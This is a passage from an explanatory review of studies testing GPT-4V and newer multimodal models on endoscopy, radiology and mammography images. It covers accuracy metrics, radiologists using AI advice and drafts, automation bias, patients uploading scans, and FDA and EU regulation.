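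The prompt for that case told GPT-4V that the picture showed "intestinal polyp disease". The output described a raised, reddish lesion as a possible polyp and stated that its type could not be determined from the picture. This was a sensible answer, but the prompt had already supplied the diagnosis. The other five prompts only asked for a report. Liu, Jiang and colleagues concluded that the hint had made little difference, since most statements were uncertain with or without it. But they compared different pictures, and isolating the hint's effect would have required running the same picture with both prompts.

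The second case showed an operation. GPT-4V identified a medical instrument and a metallic reflection, which it described as possibly caused by the camera's light. The team found this astonishing, but recognising a shiny metal object is ordinary image recognition and gives little evidence of whether the model can recognise disease.

The paper's overview says that GPT-4V located a lesion precisely in these cases and was highly effective at detecting abnormal areas, but the results section says that it struggled to identify and grade disease and that most of the content was uncertain. Neither of the two answers in the main text gives a lesion's position, and the team did not calculate the overlap with the correct outline, so the evidence does not support the claim of precise location.

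The team itself rated GPT-4V lower on sorting pictures into many classes, where it recognised most but not all categories. In a separate test on video frames of gallbladder surgery, the model had to name the instrument, the action and the tissue. It recognised common instruments and actions but could only guess at the tissue from its colour and texture.

### 1,587 pictures and 27 labels

In the larger test, in October 2023, another team used a script to send GPT-4V 1,587 pictures from GastroVision, a collection from hospitals in Norway and Sweden, with a new session for each picture. The model had to choose one of 27 labels, or "none", without explaining its choice. The labels covered diseases, normal tissue, landmarks such as the outlet of the stomach, and items such as instruments.

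The team reported macro averages, which give every label equal weight however many pictures it has, so a model that does well only on common findings scores lower than its overall accuracy would suggest. Suppose a test has 90 pictures of normal bowel, 5 of polyps and 5 of ulcers, and a model answers "normal" every time. It is right 90% of the time. But its recall, the share of each group that it labels correctly, is 100% for normal bowel and zero for polyps and ulcers, so its macro recall is 33%. Its precision, the share of its answers with a given label that are correct, is 90% for "normal". If the two labels it never used count as zero, its macro precision is 30%.

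| Measure | GPT-4V | DenseNet-121, trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Macro precision | 11.2% | 73.9% |
| Macro recall | 9.1% | 62.3% |
| All pictures correct | 20.3% | – |

Choosing one of the 27 labels at random would give a macro recall of about 4%, so GPT-4V did only slightly better than chance on this measure. DenseNet-121 is an image-recognition network whose developers had left out labels with fewer than 25 pictures. Leaving them out probably explains little of the gap, because GPT-4V did about as badly on the rare labels as on the others.

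The same team tested GPT-4V on chest X-rays and skin photographs, where its false alarms resembled those in Regensburg. On 668 X-rays, it detected 94% of enlarged hearts but also reported most normal hearts as enlarged (specificity 15%). On 656 skin photographs, its first diagnosis was right 6.2% of the time. It diagnosed melanoma in situ, an early skin cancer, in 37.8% of cases, although fewer than 1% had it.

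### Why the two tests disagree

The six endoscopy pictures, like the Shanghai team's cases, were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. The Georgia team also marked much of the content as uncertain.

The images and labels made the larger test harder. Every picture in Kvasir-SEG shows a polyp, so "possible polyp" is always a correct answer. GastroVision has separate labels for bowel polyps, stomach polyps, polyps lifted and dyed before removal, and polyps already removed, so "possible polyp" would not have been specific enough. Kvasir-SEG and CVC-ClinicDB were also public years before GPT-4V's training ended in 2022, so the model may have seen their pictures. *GastroVision* (2023) appeared after training ended.

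Differences in scoring widened the gap further. The Georgia team could give credit for each accurate detail in a report, while the GastroVision test gave credit only for the right label. That may have been too strict, because a frame can show both a polyp and an instrument, and a model that named the polyp would be marked wrong if the label was "accessory tools". No doctors took the same 27-way test, so there is no way to tell how much the overlapping labels lowered the model's score.

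The GastroVision result is still the better guide to GPT-4V's accuracy, because the team set the images and answers in advance and counted every error. The result may understate what the model could see, but the six cases do not show that the model could identify diseases.

### Finding polyps and naming their type

A simpler task gave a more favourable result. Khalafi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models versus Machine Learning Models Performance on Polyp Detection*, used 2,258 colonoscopy images, half showing polyps, from 428 patients at two clinics. They ran the November 2023 version of GPT-4V in spring 2024 and compared it with ResNet50, a network they had trained on the clinics' images. The polyp types came from laboratory reports.

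The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For polyp type, the score is an average weighted by the number of images of each type. The last row gives the calculated scores for a program that always answers "polyp" in the first task and "tubular adenoma", the most common type, in the second.

| Model | Finding polyps | Naming the type |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91.4% | 74.9% |
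| GPT-4V | 81.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.4% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.4% | 6.2% |
| Same answer every time | about 67% | about 54% |

GPT-4V could detect polyps to some extent, but not as well as a network trained to do so. It was worse at identifying their type than a program that ignored the pictures. It failed to identify any of the 46 test pictures of villous, tubulovillous, inflammatory and hyperplastic polyps. Of these, 22 showed hyperplastic polyps, which doctors can sometimes leave in place.

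The prompt made a large difference in a pilot by Khalafi and colleagues on about 15% of the test pictures. When they asked "What is this image?" and then asked for the type of polyp, GPT-4V's F1 for naming the type was 0.13. It rose to 0.55 with a long prompt that assigned the role of a gastroenterologist and listed seven possible answers. The list probably accounts for part of the gain, because it gave the model the expected form of answer. On the remaining pictures the score fell to 0.41. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for finding polyps fell much further, from 0.73 in the pilot to 0.19, for reasons that are unclear. Because scores can change this much, a small pilot is a poor basis for choosing a model.

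### Newer models on endoscopy

Accuracy has improved since, most clearly in naming lesions. EndoBench has 6,832 multiple-choice questions covering all four procedures. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.5% correctly and GPT-4o 41.7%. Two clinicians averaged 74.1%, but they answered only 255 of the questions, none of which required coordinates, so the comparison is approximate.

*GI-Bench* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, January 2026) compared 12 models with six junior doctors at a Shanghai hospital on 60 pictures, three for each of 20 conditions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both reached a macro F1 of 0.64 for naming the condition. Trainees scored 0.49, and endoscopists with under five years of independent practice scored 0.73. The difference between the two models and the endoscopists was not statistically significant, but 60 pictures are too few to show that they were equally good. Every picture contained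 a lesion, so the test could not measure false alarms.

The models were worse at locating lesions. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a mean IoU of 0.39, compared with 0.51 for the trainees and 0.54 for the endoscopists. On the full collection, GPT-4o scored 0.03, so its boxes barely overlapped the lesions on average.

Three experienced endoscopists also rated descriptions of the findings without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o scored higher than the junior endoscopists for language (4.3 versus 3.4) but lower for factual accuracy (1.4 versus 2.9). Zhu and colleagues found that the models' descriptions included invented details, such as blood vessel patterns, that made them sound complete.

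High scores for polyp type can also mislead when most of the polyps belong to one group. Vences, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, tested five models on 132 polyps from three Canadian hospitals. Under a standard visual classification, all five had an F1 above 0.9 for separating polyps that could become cancer from those that could not. But 114 of the 132 could become cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.93 by putting every polyp in that group. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 had the highest specificity, at 33%. European guidelines recommend at least 80% specificity and 90% sensitivity before doctors leave a polyp in place based on its appearance. The reference diagnoses here also came from experts looking at pictures, not from laboratory results.

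Polyp shape caused similar problems. Massimi, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language model for interpreting the Paris classification of colorectal polyps* that GPT-4o was 55% accurate at telling flat-based polyps from those on a stalk, compared with 76% for experts and 77% for less experienced endoscopists.

### Software built to find polyps

Endoscopists already have software that marks possible polyps on live video. Several randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with it, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*. Other trials examined patients twice and found that the software reduced the number of missed adenomas. Estimates of the share of polyps that doctors miss range from 2–26% in *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification* to as high as 45.9% in *A computer-aided system improves the performance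 of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

One such system was trained on 256,220 images from 5,000 patients. *Deep Learning Empowers Endoscopic Detection and Polyps Classification* reports a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 97.2% on new data from three hospitals. Specificity has to be this high because the software processes so many frames. If a doctor withdraws the camera over six minutes at 25 frames a second, the software processes 9,000 frames, and a specificity of 97.2% on frames without a polyp still produces about 250 false alarms.

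General models may be catching up with specialized software in detection. Vences and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro detected polyps about as well as purpose-built software, although Gemini 1.5 Pro had done very poorly on the Iranian pictures. *Colon-Bench* (2026) tested newer models on short colonoscopy clips. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified the clips with an F1 of 80.7%, well ahead of Endo-CLIP, a model designed for endoscopy. The best models outlined lesions with an IoU of 45–48%, but they drew only three boxes per lesion, and a separate tracking program followed the lesion through the clip.

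## The arguments for and against clinical use

Most researchers who tested GPT-4V in 2023 advised against letting it read medical images on its own. Supporters of clinical use have since argued instead that such a model could help a doctor who checks its work, that its exam scores show competence, that later models have made the 2023 tests out of date, and that patients will upload their scans anyway.

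### Error rates and reading alone

Brin and colleagues concluded that doctors could not trust GPT-4V to read images on its own, because it reported a disease that wasn't there on more than 40% of their hospital images. Senkaiahliyan's team in Toronto and Yan's at Lehigh reached similar conclusions, and OpenAI had ruled out medical use when it released the model. Chad Klochko, who led the study of radiology examination questions, told RSNA that the model's use in "information-critical fields such as radiology" was limited for now. These teams used different images, prompts and marking rules, so a flaw in any one study can't explain their agreement.

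One reply is that radiologists make mistakes too, so a rule that excluded any reader with a noticeable error rate would also exclude them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which readers accepted 70.5% of the reports written by AI alone and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. The AI reports missed findings in 18.5% of the ratings, compared with 17.8% for the radiologists' reports.

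The reply shows that the case against standalone reading applies to particular models. That case still holds for GPT-4V, which made far more errors than the doctors who read the same images in Regensburg. But MAIRA-X, a model designed for chest X-ray reports, came close to human quality in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025). Radiologists found no error in 97.4% of its sentences and 97.7% of those in the original reports. At least one sentence was wrong in 12.3% of MAIRA-X's reports and 11.0% of the originals. Its developers still present it as a tool for drafting reports that a radiologist then checks.

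### Radiologists with GPT-4 beside them

A model that is too unreliable to work alone could still be useful as a second opinion. The earliest direct test, run in May and June 2023, used GPT-4 without image input. *The virtual reference radiologist* (Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues, 2024) describes how six radiology residents in Aachen read 40 X-ray, CT, MRI and angiography (blood vessel) studies, each with a short description of the patient. The residents gave up to three diagnoses per study, then read the same studies again, this time able to type any question to GPT-4.

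| 240 readings | Alone | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among three | 181 (75.4%) | 188 (78.3%) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 154 (64.2%) | 163 (67.9%) |

Neither gain was statistically significant. After consulting GPT-4, the residents corrected 12 wrong readings and changed 4 right ones to wrong ones. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Some of the gain may also have come from seeing the cases twice, since the assisted session always came second. It took place six days later on average, and sometimes on the same day.

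The residents' confidence rose significantly, although their accuracy barely changed. The rise came from the less experienced residents, while the two most experienced became slightly less confident on every type of scan except X-rays. Accuracy on X-rays fell with GPT-4's help, and Siepmann and colleagues suspected that the residents had relied on it too much. In one case, a resident had correctly put a benign liver growth first on the list but moved it to second after consulting GPT-4.

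Siepmann and colleagues classed 23 of GPT-4's 309 replies (7.4%) as hallucinations. For example, a resident described a liver lesion with a density of 20 to 30 units on the CT scale, and GPT-4 suggested a fatty tumour, although fat measures about −100. They judged that the hallucinations had not made the residents' lists of diagnoses worse.

In this arrangement, the residents looked at the scans and GPT-4 supplied knowledge about which diseases fit their descriptions. GPT-4 could not help with a finding a resident had overlooked. A 2026 study reported by AuntMinnie had the same limitation. GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from 12 doctors' descriptions of brain MRI scans, and its accuracy closely followed the quality of those descriptions.

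AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a Seoul team tested models on 100 chest cases. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given a radiologist's written description of the images, while GPT-4o was right in 27% when given the images themselves. The article attributes the improvement to the written descriptions, but the models also differed, so it is unclear how much of the 49-point gap came from the input. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that a model that helps with written findings will also help with images.

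### One experiment with advice on images

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of a second opinion from a model of GPT-4V's generation. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge, with at least one CT or MRI image per case. One group worked without help, and the others received GPT-4's advice, based on the text and images, in one of three formats.

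| Format of the advice | Radiologists | GPT-4 alone correct | Gain over the unaided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 30 | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points, not significant |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning improved considerably. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning let them check the advice and override it when it was wrong, but the figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. They did clearly worse with lists of diagnoses, adopting a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The reasoning format also produced more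 correct advice. When the team restricted the analysis to cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning format's advantage was no longer significant.

The experiment shows that GPT-4's advice can help radiologists on quiz cases, but not that the help came from its reading of the scans. The printed example states that MRI showed a mass in the eye socket and that other scans showed many masses in the liver. From this description, GPT-4 could suggest cancer that had spread from the eye without reading the image. Buckley's team had already found that GPT-4V could answer the longest NEJM quizzes just as well without their pictures. The experiment did not measure harm to patients, and its team left tests in routine care to future research.

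### Drafted reports in working hospitals

Radiologists already edit drafts by trainees, so editing a machine's drafts would change their routine very little. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) tested machine drafts in a 12-hospital system in Chicago between November 2023 and April 2024. Their model wrote a draft within seconds of each X-ray, and the radiologist could choose to start from it.

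Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds per study with the draft and 189 seconds without it, a saving of 15.5% across 11,980 studies. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the reports, without knowing which had started as AI drafts, found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of an equal number written before. The drafts saved time even though the edits to a typical chest X-ray draft amounted to about a third of its words. But the radiologists were not randomly assigned to use the drafts, and Huang and colleagues asked for experiments to confirm the result.

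Later results were similar. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* says that drafts for 52,230 CT studies at the same university made reporting nearly a quarter more efficient. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* says that drafts cut the average reading time of five radiologists from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds in a test on 758 chest X-rays. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists who edited drafts from a DeepSeek-based system worked 21.5% faster than colleagues without drafts, and experts rated their reports higher. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* reports better accuracy on bedside chest X-rays when AI filled in a structured form in advance.

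None of these studies tested GPT-4V or a general chatbot. The Chicago model was much smaller than GPT-4 and was trained on the health system's own reports. Jiang's team had found that GPT-4V could write usable reports when given the correct list of findings. The findings it produced itself were not adequate for drafting, and a radiologist who has to replace them saves little time.

### Automation bias

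Drafts and second opinions are safe only if the doctor notices when they are wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Most experiments on this bias involve mammography.

In a well-known 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion that the radiologists believed came from AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

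*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how real errors by a commercial AI product affected mammogram readers. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without the software, and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images less often when the software was on, so the lack of an alert seems to have shortened their search. But on the 14 images with false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the software.

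GPT-4V called some normal scans abnormal and some abnormal scans normal. The second error, which Wu and colleagues saw in many cases, is more dangerous when a doctor relies on the model.

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and colleagues recommend that radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI's answer, but their own results suggest that this isn't enough to prevent bias toward that answer. They had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Radiologists followed the altered ratings 36.1% of the time when they saw them first, and changed their own reading to match 33.9% of the time when they had read the mammogram first. A heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI cut both rates roughly in half. The test had far more cancers and AI errors than a real clinic,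 so these rates show that the bias exists but do not estimate how often it occurs in practice.

GPT-4V's boxes rarely covered the right area, so they were not a reliable substitute for the heatmap. It also gave written explanations, but these can mislead readers. In the Seoul study, better explanations made readers more likely to accept correct advice, but each step up the quality scale also raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by 71%. In one case, GPT-4o or GPT-5 gave a persuasive but wrong account of a tumour in the chest wall, and four of five readers accepted it. Readers with more expertise were less likely to be misled.

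Assistance from an accurate model can be worthwhile despite automation bias, because the model gives doctors few wrong answers to adopt. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of a specialist model. They corrected 477 diagnoses (9.1%) that had been wrong without it and were less accurate on 32 (0.6%), including 12 in which they adopted the model's error.

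GPT-4V was wrong on about 65 of every 100 images from an Israeli hospital. A doctor who accepted a third of those wrong answers would make about 22 errors per 100 images from this alone. Most doctors would probably stop trusting it well before making that many errors, but they would then spend time reading its answers and gain nothing from them.

### Examination scores as evidence of competence

The claim that GPT-4V was as competent as a physician rests on studies such as Jin's, in which it scored slightly higher on NEJM quizzes than physicians working from memory. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone did better on their 20 cases than every group of radiologists, including those who had its help.

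The usual objection is that such tests do not measure the ability to read images. This objection is strong because GPT-4V could answer many of the questions without the picture and often gave a flawed explanation for a right answer. Klochko called its tendency to reach correct diagnoses from misread images "alarming". MAI-DxO's high scores were based on written findings, so they don't show that a model can read images either.

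Question wording can also sway a model's answer. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports a 2026 study that added three misleading prompts to radiology questions. With a prompt that appealed to an authority, mean accuracy was 63.7% on text-only questions and 14.6% on questions with images. The other two prompts also left mean accuracy below 20% on questions with images. A referral that names a suspected disease could mislead a model in a hospital, as the kidney stone case misled GPT-4V.

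The scores still show that the model had learned a good deal of medicine. The Seoul study found a practical use for that knowledge, with a radiologist describing the images and the model suggesting diagnoses. But it is a mistake to assume that a model that can describe what a disease looks like can also find it on a scan.

### An early model in a chat window

Supporters of newer systems point out that the 2023 tests used an early model, often through the ChatGPT interface, with short prompts and few images. The interface does not seem to explain the poor results. Brin's team used it for the first version of their study and the API for the larger journal version, and GPT-4V performed similarly on diseased images in both, getting 11 of 36 (31%) correct in the first and 41 of 111 (37%) in the second.

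The age of the model is a better objection, but it applies to only some of the findings.

| Finding from the 2023 tests | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|
| Error and hallucination rates | Can expire. Each model needs its own figures. |
| Boxes around the wrong area | Can expire. GPT-5.5 does better, though still poorly. |
| Refusals and the limit of four images | Can expire. OpenAI has already raised the limit. |
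| Different answers to the same question | Can expire, but only a repeat test can show it. |
| Questions answerable without the image | Remains. A model that knows more medicine can answer more of them. |
| Slices that an expert chose | Remains. The test leaves out the search through the scan. |
| Few or no normal images | Remains. The test can't measure false alarms. |
| No comparison with doctors on the same images | Remains. The score has no human benchmark. |

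Text clues become a bigger problem as models improve, so a rising score on a test that contains them is weaker evidence of better image reading than it was in 2023.

Some error rates have improved, as GPT-5's stroke result did, but others have not. ChatGPT-5.2 wrongly flagged most patients without breast cancer, and the current models in Gurram's study often reported lesions that the researchers had erased. Neither the old scores nor a recent release date can prove whether a new model is safe. A hospital would also have to repeat its tests whenever the model changed. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Paola Clauser, a breast imaging specialist in Vienna, recommends regular local checks even for approved mammography software, because updates can change its performance without the people reading the scans noticing.

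### Patients who upload their own scans

Patients use AI for health questions without waiting for clinical trials. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Goldman (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* that some of them upload medical scans. Ashley Alexander, who runs OpenAI's health products, argues that people already search the internet for medical answers, that many lack timely care, and that AI can make those answers clearer.

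OpenAI says its products support medical care but do not replace it. Its January 2026 announcement of a health section within ChatGPT, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, describes the feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Users can connect medical records and upload photos and files. The announcement gives blood tests, appointments and insurance as examples, and neither permits nor forbids questions about scans. OpenAI repeated the disclaimer later in 2026 when it opened the feature to users across the United States. In 2025, it had clarified that people should not use ChatGPT for personalised medical advice, which many readers took as a ban on health answers. OpenAI replied that its guidelines had not changed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health to Bring AI Into Everyday Medical Conversations*.

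OpenAI's messages about scans are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 its developer guide described the models as unsuitable for reading CT scans, but its marketing for ChatGPT Health showed users asking how to examine scans and lab results, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*. Alexander has defended the product by saying that the latest models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time. That figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluations of health conversations, and OpenAI has not presented it as a measure of how well the models read images.

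Many people upload scans to chatbots, which is a good reason to make chatbots safer but is not evidence that they read scans accurately. Patients are also in a worse position than the doctors in the assisted-reading studies, because expertise protected readers from persuasive errors. Futurism reports that after Elon Musk encouraged people to give medical data to Grok, his company's chatbot, users received hallucinated diagnoses from their X-rays and PET scans. In 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his care for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. The claim is unproven, and reports of the lawsuit do not mention a scan.

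For a patient who already has a radiologist's report, the evidence favours uploading the report rather than the image. These models have done best at explaining written findings, and the patient can take the explanation back to the doctor. A patient without a report doesn't have that choice, and a false "normal" from the model could persuade them not to seek one.

### What regulators would ask

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that gives doctors advice, but not software that analyses medical images. The maker of image-reading software therefore has to go through the FDA, usually by showing that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. If no comparable product exists, the FDA has a separate route for new types of device with low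 to moderate risk.

A chatbot's maker has to provide evidence for a stated use, which is hard when the chatbot answers any question about any picture. Model updates are another obstacle, because a change that could affect safety or performance normally needs a new review. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes, but the maker has to describe the changes and how it will test them.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis. Software that informs diagnostic decisions needs a certificate from an independent body, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The EU's AI Act adds duties for such devices, including risk management, records of the system's operation and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed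 postponing them.

The disclaimer that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis matters legally because both regulatory systems depend on the maker's intended purpose. But American regulators can also consider the company's advertising and other statements, so the disclaimer doesn't settle the question. Hospitals and software companies can't rely on it either. A company that built a scan reader on a general model would itself have to meet the rules for that product.

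As of early December 2026, no general chatbot appears to be cleared in the United States or certified in the EU to read medical images. The closest product is DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which Hall describes as reportedly one of the first cleared products of its kind based on a foundation model. Its clearance covers only specified abnormalities on chest X-rays. The report-drafting programs from Aidoc and Harrison.ai have only breakthrough designations.

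### Doctors' decisions and patients' health

None of the 2023 tests of GPT-4V measured whether it changed a doctor's decision or a patient's health. Researchers showed it images and graded its answers. When raters in Senkaiahliyan's study called an answer dangerous, they were predicting what might happen if someone followed it. Residents in Siepmann's study did change their diagnoses, but they used GPT-4 without images and worked on cases whose treatment was over.

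Error rates alone don't show whether the model helps or harms patients, because doctors may correct its wrong reports, and may ignore its correct ones or already know the answer. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomise doctors or patients to care with or without the model, then count missed diagnoses, unnecessary scans and biopsies, delays in treatment, and deaths or complications.

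Even the later studies of AI drafts mainly measured speed and report quality. Huang and colleagues came closest to studying patient outcomes, with a system that searched the drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs. It screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a collapsed lung. The flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the doctors in charge. One patient with a large collapse went home from the emergency department after a first reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented the discharge, but doctors were not shown the alerts during the study, so it could not show whether they would have helped.
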